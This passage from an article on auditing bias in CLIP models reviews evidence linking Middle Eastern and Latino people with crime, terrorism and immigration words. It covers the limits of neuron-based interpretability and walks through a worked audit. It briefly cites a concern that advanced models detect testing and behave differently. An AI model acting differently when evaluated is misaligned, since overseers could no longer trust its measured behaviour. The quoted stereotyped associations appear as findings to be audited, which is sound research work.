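| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

People perceived as Middle Eastern thus appear with crime words about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(\text{group}\mid\text{crime word})}{p(\text{group})}=\frac{p(\text{crime word}\mid\text{group})}{p(\text{crime word})}$$

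The right-hand side has the same form as the ratio that determines the ideal scores in CLIP's training. For the Middle Eastern group it is 3.06. Its logarithm is about 1.1, which corresponds to a difference of 0.011 in cosine similarity when $\tau$ is 100. If the person's group were the only information in a picture, a perfectly trained model would triple the odds of a crime caption relative to a caption that is equally common for every group. Real pictures contain much more information, so this is only a rough guide.

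A picture with a crime word in its caption may show a judge, a lawyer or a victim rather than a criminal, because the list includes "prosecution", "acquittal" and "warrant". It also includes "battery", which is common in descriptions of electronics. The result pools all 63 words, so it can't be used to tell how much of the 206% comes from "terrorist".

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for themes that are unusually common for each group. For Middle Eastern men, these included Islam, firearms and the military, which fits the terrorism neuron reported in 2021 fairly well. For Latino men, they included bullfighting, football and sports cars, and none of the top 20 themes concerned immigration. The analysis used descriptions written by a multimodal language model instead of the original captions, so some themes could reflect that model's own associations.

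The racial labels are uncertain too. Two people checked a sample of 648 images, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.654, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the eight labels were equally common, that would mean they chose the same label about 70% of the time. The software agreed with people almost as well, at 0.638. Disagreement was high for White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, and the 2021 claims are about two of these groups.

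Random labelling errors would usually make the groups look more alike, so the true difference could be larger than 206%. Systematic errors could instead exaggerate the difference. The team found training examples for its race classifier by searching captions for words related to each group, including country names. If many of the Middle Eastern examples came from war reporting, the classifier may have learned to treat combat clothing as a sign of Middle Eastern origin. It would then label too many people in violent scenes as Middle Eastern, making the association with crime words look stronger than it is.

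### From captions to model behaviour

Finding an association in the captions does not show that a model learned it from them. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender. They took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated how often each appears in captions of pictures showing only women or only men. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associate the same words with women or men.

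The two measures agreed closely. A straight line fitted to the caption counts explained 57% to 71% of the variation in one CLIP model, depending on the test pictures, and 12 models followed the same trend. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as explaining 60–70% of gender bias. That figure describes how well caption counts predict which words lean male or female, so it does not mean that correcting the captions would remove 60–70% of the harm. The fit was worse for the word list by Hamidieh and colleagues, which includes many adjectives that often describe things other than people.

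For race, the results were inconclusive because too few captions combined the relevant words with people who were not White. The captions link Middle Eastern people with crime, and CLIP models link them with terrorism. Girrbach and colleagues showed that the strength of gender associations in the captions predicts their strength in the models, but nobody has shown this for race, where the 2021 claims need support.

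Hamidieh and colleagues' check of the training data is similarly incomplete because it covered only occupations and gender, not "terrorist" and race. They found that 69% of LAION-400M captions containing "nurse" and a gendered pronoun used a female one.

### Newer models and larger datasets

The successors to the 2021 CLIP models were trained on different and often much larger datasets. The best predictor of a model's bias seems to be its training dataset rather than its size.

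Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 tests on 131 CLIP models, including OpenAI's nine. Most of the tests compare how closely two social groups match pleasant and unpleasant words or pictures, using an effect size like the one for MMBias. The choice of training dataset had a significant effect, but model size and dataset size did not. The baseline was CC12M, a small dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic word. Effect sizes were 0.35 higher for models trained on OpenAI's data than for the baseline, 0.33 higher for LAION and 0.61 higher for DFN, a dataset filtered by a neural network to improve performance.

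The similar figures for OpenAI and LAION give only a little support for using LAION as a substitute, because they are averages over tests that include flowers and insects. Two datasets can have the same average and still differ on a particular stereotype.

Ghate and colleagues also found that results depended on whether the test used words or pictures. When they compared photographs of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the average result for race was the opposite of the usual human bias: photographs of African Americans were closer to the pleasant words than photographs of European Americans were. A model could place Black faces closer to "wonderful" on average and still associate them with "felon", so measuring general pleasantness is a poor substitute for testing a specific stereotype.

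Another large comparison seems to contradict the finding about filtered data. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models on the group of pictures they handled worst. In one test, models had to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object could be misleading. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection got 78.7% right in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Larger models did slightly worse on average than smaller ones with everything else the same.

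The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of bias. Sarridis and colleagues tested cars and hair colour, not ethnic stereotypes, so their "bias" is mostly a model's tendency to use misleading clues. Filtering for captions that describe their pictures well may help a model recognise a pickup truck on a city street without weakening any association between a group of people and unpleasant words.

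More training data does not reliably reduce bias either. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that increasing SigLIP's training data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples did not reduce its association between gender and occupation, though it did narrow the differences in accuracy between groups. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* compared 43 CLIP models and found that the more widely people share a bias about faces, the more strongly the models reproduce it. Subtler impressions, such as who looks trustworthy, emerged only in models trained on the largest dataset. If the same holds for stereotypes about terrorism, which are very widely known, they should appear in most models of this type.

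In *Data Matters Most* (2025), Al Sahili, Patras and Purver compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which was trained with the same objective on different data. Using a larger image encoder reduced gender bias in CLIP but increased both gender and racial bias in OpenCLIP. The best method for reducing bias depended on the model's data and size, and no method removed bias completely. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters most. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (2025), the same team audited four multilingual models in ten languages, including an already debiased version of SigLIP 2, and found that adding languages did not bring the expected reduction in bias.

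These audits suggest that it is risky to generalise from one model to another. A finding about OpenAI's 2021 data may not hold for a model trained on filtered data in 2026, and a larger or newer model may be worse. Most of the audits measure gender, broad racial categories or pleasantness, so they provide little direct evidence about associations with terrorism or immigration.

### Comparing the evidence with the 2021 neurons

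The independent evidence is strongest for terrorism and weakest for neuron 1257:

| 2021 association | Model behaviour | Public training data |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism with the Middle East or Islam | "Terrorist" is the closest word to Arab pictures (Janghorbani and de Melo) and scores 1.05–1.11 for Middle Eastern faces (Hamidieh and colleagues) | Middle Eastern people appear with crime words 206% more than expected (Girrbach and colleagues) |
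| Immigration with Latin America | "Undocumented" is the closest word to Mexican pictures (Janghorbani and de Melo) and scores 0.64 for Latino faces (Hamidieh and colleagues) | No measurement of immigration words; Latino people appear with crime words 19% more than expected (Girrbach and colleagues) |
| Dark-skinned people with gorillas | Animal labels for about 14% of Black faces (Agarwal and colleagues) | No measurement |

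Coincidence is now a much less likely explanation for the first two rows. A neuron might respond to two subjects by accident, but that would not make other models associate the same subjects in tests on thousands of photographs. The auditors included "terrorist" and "undocumented" in their lists because they expected stereotypes, but CLIP could have placed those words closest to some other group.

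The evidence that the model contains an association is stronger than the evidence for the labels of particular neurons. Janghorbani and de Melo tested a related model trained on the same data as RN50x4, while the numerical scores by Hamidieh and colleagues come from a model trained on different data. Both models are vision transformers, which have no counterpart to neuron 1895. The behaviour evidently does not require that neuron, and RN50x4 might behave much the same without it.

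Agreement between a unit and the model's behaviour does not show that the unit causes the behaviour, because the training data could cause both. If captions often mention terrorism beside pictures of Middle Eastern people, training could produce a neuron that responds to both subjects and an output that associates them, even if the neuron contributes almost nothing to that output.

Researchers could begin to separate these possibilities by running the FairFace search on RN50x4 itself and recording the terrorism neuron's activation for every face. If the faces closest to "a photo of a terrorist" barely activate the neuron, it cannot be what puts them at the top of the results. If they activate it strongly, it could be the cause, but only ablating it and ranking the same faces again would show whether it affects their ranking.

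## What units add to an audit

In its 2021 blog post, OpenAI hoped that interpretability tools would help practitioners find harmful associations ahead of time. That hope has some support, since Goh and colleagues reported the terrorism neuron in 2021, two years before Janghorbani and de Melo found "terrorist" at the top of CLIP's list for pictures of Arab people. But the stereotype was already well known, and anyone with a list of words could have run the same output test in 2021. Studying units is worth an auditor's time only if they can do something that a word list can't.

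That depends on the purpose. Auditors could use units for at least three, which need very different evidence:

| Use | What the auditor has to show | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | A plausible pattern in what activates the unit | Time spent on a test that finds nothing |
| Explaining a measured disparity | A disparity in the outputs that shrinks more when someone alters this unit than when someone alters others | A repair in the wrong place |
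| Certifying that a model is free of a bias | That any disparity is below a stated limit in a stated application | Harm to people who relied on the certificate |

### Suggesting what to test

A behavioural audit covers only the associations that somebody thought to include. Goh and colleagues describe one that most people would leave out. One CLIP neuron responds to children, toys, children's drawings and words such as "mom" and "parent". They point out that CLIP could easily treat parents differently when a child's drawing is in the background.

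If a recruitment firm ranked stills from video interviews by their similarity to "a focused professional", a child's drawing on the wall could lower a candidate's rank, even though the phrase doesn't mention children. An auditor could easily test this by pasting the drawing into several hundred stills, pasting a neutral picture of the same size into copies of the same stills, and comparing the scores. Goh and colleagues offer the example as a possibility and report no such test. Their emotion results are stronger leads, because they found the link between "pressured" and the Asian culture neuron in the model's weights. An auditor working from well-known stereotypes might never have tried that pairing.

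Weak evidence is enough for choosing which neurons to investigate, because a proper test follows. In a hypothetical audit of 40 suspicious neurons, 36 tests might lead nowhere and four might find real problems. The real success rate is unknown, and it's unclear whether an hour spent browsing neurons turns up more than an hour spent reading users' complaints. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't emerge in controlled tests. For example, a rejected parent might notice the problem with the drawing before any engineer does.

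A more serious worry is that striking units draw attention away from more common problems. A bias spread thinly over hundreds of neurons has no label to quote, so it is easier to overlook than a shocking unit such as neuron 1257. In the study of attention heads by Yasser and colleagues, the model recognised 89.3% of the young security guards and only 44.8% of the older ones, but ablating the heads selected for age did not narrow the gap. An auditor who followed up only the biases with identifiable heads would have pursued gender and dropped age. Starting with gender would have been reasonable, since it had significant disparities in 19 occupations, compared with 7 for age. To avoid missing biases like the one for age, auditors can reserve part of the budget for output tests chosen independently of any findings about units.

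### Explaining a measured disparity

An auditor can look for units that help explain a gap only after someone has measured it in the outputs, as with the female doctors whom CLIP labelled as nurses. Tracing part of that problem to the head L23H4 would also have given an auditor a reason to check other occupations, such as craftspeople, for the same fault.

Knowing where to intervene is a weaker selling point than it sounds, because developers can reduce bias without finding any units. An and colleagues compared their own method, DebiasLens, with several alternatives on one CLIP model. These are the gender skew scores for face searches with four kinds of prompt, where lower is better:

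| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| DebiasLens, features in the image encoder | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| DebiasLens, features in the text encoder | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| Bend-VLM, which adjusts the vectors for each query | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |

Bend-VLM needs no labelled features, and it did better than either version of DebiasLens on occupations and activities. On activities, switching off features in the image encoder did not help. With DebiasLens, though, another person can inspect a record of which features the developer removed. An and colleagues report that it also worked outside CLIP, cutting a measure of gender disparity in the chatbot-style model InternVL2 by 40–50%.

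A readable label can also seem to explain something when it doesn't. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write 600 audit reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. For some reports, it was given notes on what happened inside a second model as that model processed the passage, including the labels of sparse-autoencoder features. In a control condition, the notes came from the wrong passage. Reports cited an average of 10.1 pieces of evidence with the right notes and 9.7 with the wrong ones. The model writing the reports used about 96% of the available feature labels even when they came from the wrong passage.

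Reviewers then scored the reports from 1 to 5. Replacing ordinary evidence from the passage with internal evidence barely changed correctness (4.60 against 4.68) but lowered the score for grounding claims in the text from 4.52 to 3.25. Supplying both kinds of evidence restored the grounding and raised usefulness from 4.68 to 4.92, although misuse of evidence also increased. Yoo suggests internal evidence may work best as a secondary signal.

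The report writer was a language model with 7 billion parameters, and human auditors of CLIP might be more careful. But an audit team could easily use the same control by giving some reviewers the record of an unrelated neuron under the name of the suspect one. If those reviewers find the explanation as convincing as reviewers who saw the real record do, the real record isn't making the explanation more convincing.

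### The missing San Francisco neuron

Certification is the most demanding use of units in an audit, and the one for which they are least useful. CLIP recognises San Francisco without having a San Francisco neuron, and researchers at OpenAI could not trace the ability to a combination of meaningful parts, such as "California" and "city", either. A search of the neurons would have missed this ability. OpenAI rightly concluded that a simple analysis of neurons cannot completely document a model's behaviour.

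A harmful association could go unnoticed in the same way if many neurons each contributed a little. If 100 neurons each brought pictures of people from one country 0.0001 closer to "a criminal" than to "a shopkeeper", together they would add 0.01, enough to multiply the odds of "a criminal" by about 2.7. Each one alone would multiply them by only about 1.01. Nobody browsing the catalogue would notice a neuron with such a small effect, and ablating it would change almost nothing.

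How reassuring is an unsuccessful search, then? Say the auditor starts out thinking that the association is as likely as not, and that a search wrongly reports a unit in 10% of the models without the association. If it also finds a unit in 60% of the models that have the association, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.4}{0.5\times 0.4+0.5\times 0.9}\approx 31\%$$

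If the search succeeds in 20% of such models, the probability falls only to 47%. Nobody has measured these rates for CLIP. A high success rate would be surprising, since even harmless region neurons appear in some models and not others.

Sparse autoencoders partly address this problem, because they look for directions and could in principle find one for San Francisco. But they can still miss associations, depending on their training images and on which groups someone has labelled. A better search would make a null result more informative, but it would not prove that an association is absent.

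Certification needs a narrower claim and a test of outputs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as judging evidence against a specified claim, a scope and criteria for deciding whether the claim holds. "CLIP is not racist" has no scope or criteria. "This photo app labels fewer than one in 1,000 pictures of dark-skinned people as an animal" has both, and one can test it. If the app makes no such error on $n$ randomly chosen pictures from its users, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly

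$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 pictures, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%. An app that handles 100 million such pictures could still make up to 100,000 of these errors, so the auditor might well want a much larger sample. Searching the units doesn't provide a comparable limit.

### How much access an auditor needs

Several recent publications argue for giving auditors more than a model's outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* concludes that access to a model's internals, training data and documentation allows substantially more scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such access as currently highly limited and expects it to become increasingly important. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) raises the concern that advanced models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. This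 is a weak reason to look inside CLIP, which turns a picture into a vector and has no evident way to behave differently for an evaluator.

The most relevant experiment so far suggests that outputs are more useful than internal layers for measuring differences between groups. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied an auditor's access to internal layers, number of queries and computing power. When the auditor had to estimate how far a small classifier's average predictions differed between two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than access to internal layers. Internal access was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's answer to a different input.

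The fairness result is unsurprising, because the quantity being measured was a property of the outputs and the auditor already knew which groups to compare. The classifiers were also tiny, with five input values each. The experiment therefore supports putting resources into pictures and queries when measuring a known disparity, but it doesn't show whether access to internals helps auditors discover an unsuspected one. The manipulation result gives regulators a reason to want internal access when they have to rely on a company's own figures.

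Anyone can examine the neurons in OpenAI's CLIP, but the captions it was trained on are private. If researchers had access to them, a count like the one Girrbach and colleagues made for LAION-400M would probably settle more about the terrorism association than further study of neuron 1895.

### When CLIP chooses the training data

Some of CLIP's most influential outputs are similarity scores that users never see. Builders of large datasets use CLIP to score how closely each picture from the web matches its accompanying text, and discard the pairs that score below a threshold. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) note in *Who's in and who's out?* that this method produced LAION-400M, LAION-5B and DataComp-1B. Developers have used such datasets to train further CLIP models and image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

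Hong and colleagues tested what the filter discards by applying OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to 12.8 million image-text pairs and keeping the top 30%. Texts with words for LGBTQ+ identities failed more often than texts with other identity words. Pairs from non-Western websites tended to fail more often than pairs from Western ones. English texts passed 48% of the time. In a sample of pictures showing one face, software classed 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification because an already scarce group became scarcer.

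The filter also favoured familiar gender pairings. Texts containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned men, and texts containing "queen" or "girl" when they mentioned women. But the pattern was not uniform. When Hong and colleagues grouped faces by their similarity to reference portraits, as measured by CLIP, those grouped as Black passed most often and those grouped as Asian least often. They also caution that these are correlations. Some groups may appear more often on websites with good picture descriptions, and images from those sites would pass an unbiased filter too.

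Hong and colleagues studied identity words, faces, languages and websites, but not captions that accuse a nationality of crime. Such captions are worth testing because even a small association in CLIP could make them more common in the filtered data. Suppose similarities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04 and the threshold keeps 30% of pairs. If CLIP's association adds 0.01 to the similarity between pictures of people from one country and captions calling them illegal, about 39% of those pairs pass. Relative to other pairs, the accusation would then be about 30% more common in the filtered data than on the web, and the next model would be trained on that data.

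If developers also use that next model as a filter, the effect could grow. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) acknowledges that a model that filters its own training data tends to select examples that confirm what it has already learned. The paper counters this by mixing in other data. It also suggests filtering different groups to different degrees, but that requires knowing who belongs to which group.

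*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, a newer study from Google DeepMind, confirms the geographic harm of filtering. It compared models trained on three equally large collections, one filtered by CLIP, one filtered by another classifier and one sampled at random from English pairs. The CLIP-filtered collection gave the best results on Western-centric tests, but both filtered collections gave worse results than the random sample on tests of cultural diversity. Models trained on unfiltered data were still biased, matching a random picture with "Male" rather than "Female" about 85% of the time. Filtering can also help. Among the datasets that Sarridis and colleagues compared, the filtered collection DFN-5B gave the highest accuracy for the worst-served group in a test of hair colour.

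Certifying CLIP as a photo classifier would not cover its use as a filter for image-caption pairs. Auditing a filter means counting which pairs it keeps, and units can at most help auditors choose which captions to count.

### An audit from start to finish

A hypothetical news agency uses RN50x4 to search its picture library. An editor suspects that the model links Mexicans with illegality, partly because of neuron 395, the "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America. The figures below are invented.

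Before examining the model's internals, the auditor writes down what would count as a problem. Here, it would be ordinary photographs of Mexicans making up a larger share of the results in searches about crime than of the library as a whole. Nationality isn't visible in a face, so the auditor relies on the agency's captions to identify who is Mexican. The audit therefore tests how CLIP responds to cues such as faces, clothing and places.

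Neuron 395 is the obvious candidate. The auditor also calculates which neurons add most to the match with captions such as "a people smuggler", because a neuron with a harmless name could be responsible for the link. The auditor uses half of the test pictures to choose candidates and the other half to test them.

In blind labelling, eight people look at 400 pictures taken from all levels of the neuron's activation, mixed with 400 chosen using a random direction in the same layer. They describe the pictures in their own words before seeing any list of categories, and they don't know the activations or the hypothesis.

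Five of the eight labellers are Mexican or Mexican American, from different regions and backgrounds, partly because they may recognise things an outsider would miss. An outsider might describe an image as "migrants waiting", while someone from Monterrey may recognise the city's bus station on a holiday weekend. If the auditor recorded only the outsider's description, the neuron would look like a migrant detector, and the stereotype would have come from the labeller. Members of the group can also better judge which queries and pairings would hurt, including slang that an English word list omits. They should also help choose the queries, and the agency should pay them for the work.

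Labellers from the affected group might be too quick to see an insult. Blinding removes much of this risk, and comparing their descriptions with those of the other three labellers reduces it further. Where the two groups disagree, the auditor reports the disagreement instead of taking a majority vote.

The auditor collects 200 matched pairs of photographs without visible text, such as a family lunch in Puebla and a similar one in Naples. The comparison photographs come from several countries, including some in Latin America, so that the auditor can distinguish a response to Mexico from a response to the whole region. The neuron responds more strongly to the Mexican photographs.

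That difference might be typical of the layer, so the auditor runs a randomized control, measuring the same difference along 99 random directions. It is at least as large along two of them, which gives a p-value of (1 + 2)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. If it were at least as large along 40 of them, the auditor would have no reason to single out this neuron.

**Ablation.** The Mexican pictures are on average 0.010 closer to "a people smuggler" than their counterparts are. Holding the neuron at its average activation reduces the gap to 0.007, so the neuron accounts for about 30% of it. Ablating any one of 99 random neurons from the same layer narrows the gap by at most 0.001.

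**The output test.** Mexicans appear in 4% of the library's photographs of people. The auditor searches for "people smuggler" and looks at the first 100 results. Thirty show real arrests or border crossings, and the auditor sets them aside because the search should return them. The other 70 are ordinary photographs. Nine of them show Mexicans, compared with an expected 3 or so. Chance alone would produce 9 or more about once in 500 searches. The auditor repeats the test with other queries about crime, and with neutral queries to check whether the model ranks pictures of Mexicans highly for everything.

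The output test should go ahead whatever the earlier steps find, and an auditor with time for only one step should choose this one. The report then depends on the combination of results:

| Neuron responds to ordinary pictures of the group | Ablation narrows the gap more than random ablations do | Disparity in the library's searches | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The searches are biased, and the neuron accounts for a stated share of the gap in similarity |
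| Yes | No | Yes | The searches are biased, and the neuron has not explained why |
| No | No | Yes | The searches are biased, and the cause is unknown |
| Yes | Yes | None found | The model uses the association, but any effect here is below a stated limit; repeat the test before any new use |
| Yes | No | None found | The neuron responds to the group, with no demonstrated effect |
| No | No | None found | No evidence of this link in this library, down to a stated limit |

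In the first three cases the agency has to act, and it can begin before anyone explains the disparity. It might change the search engine, or stop offering searches that use the model to pick out criminals by appearance. If it alters the neuron, the auditor has to repeat the output test for other nationalities, because ablation can move errors from one group to another.

The report should also name the groups that the audit could not test. Yasser and colleagues left people labelled as non-binary out of their statistical tests because only 55 of their 25,416 photographs showed them, with fewer than 20 in any one occupation. The same might happen to Indigenous Mexicans in the agency's library, because the captions may not identify them at all.
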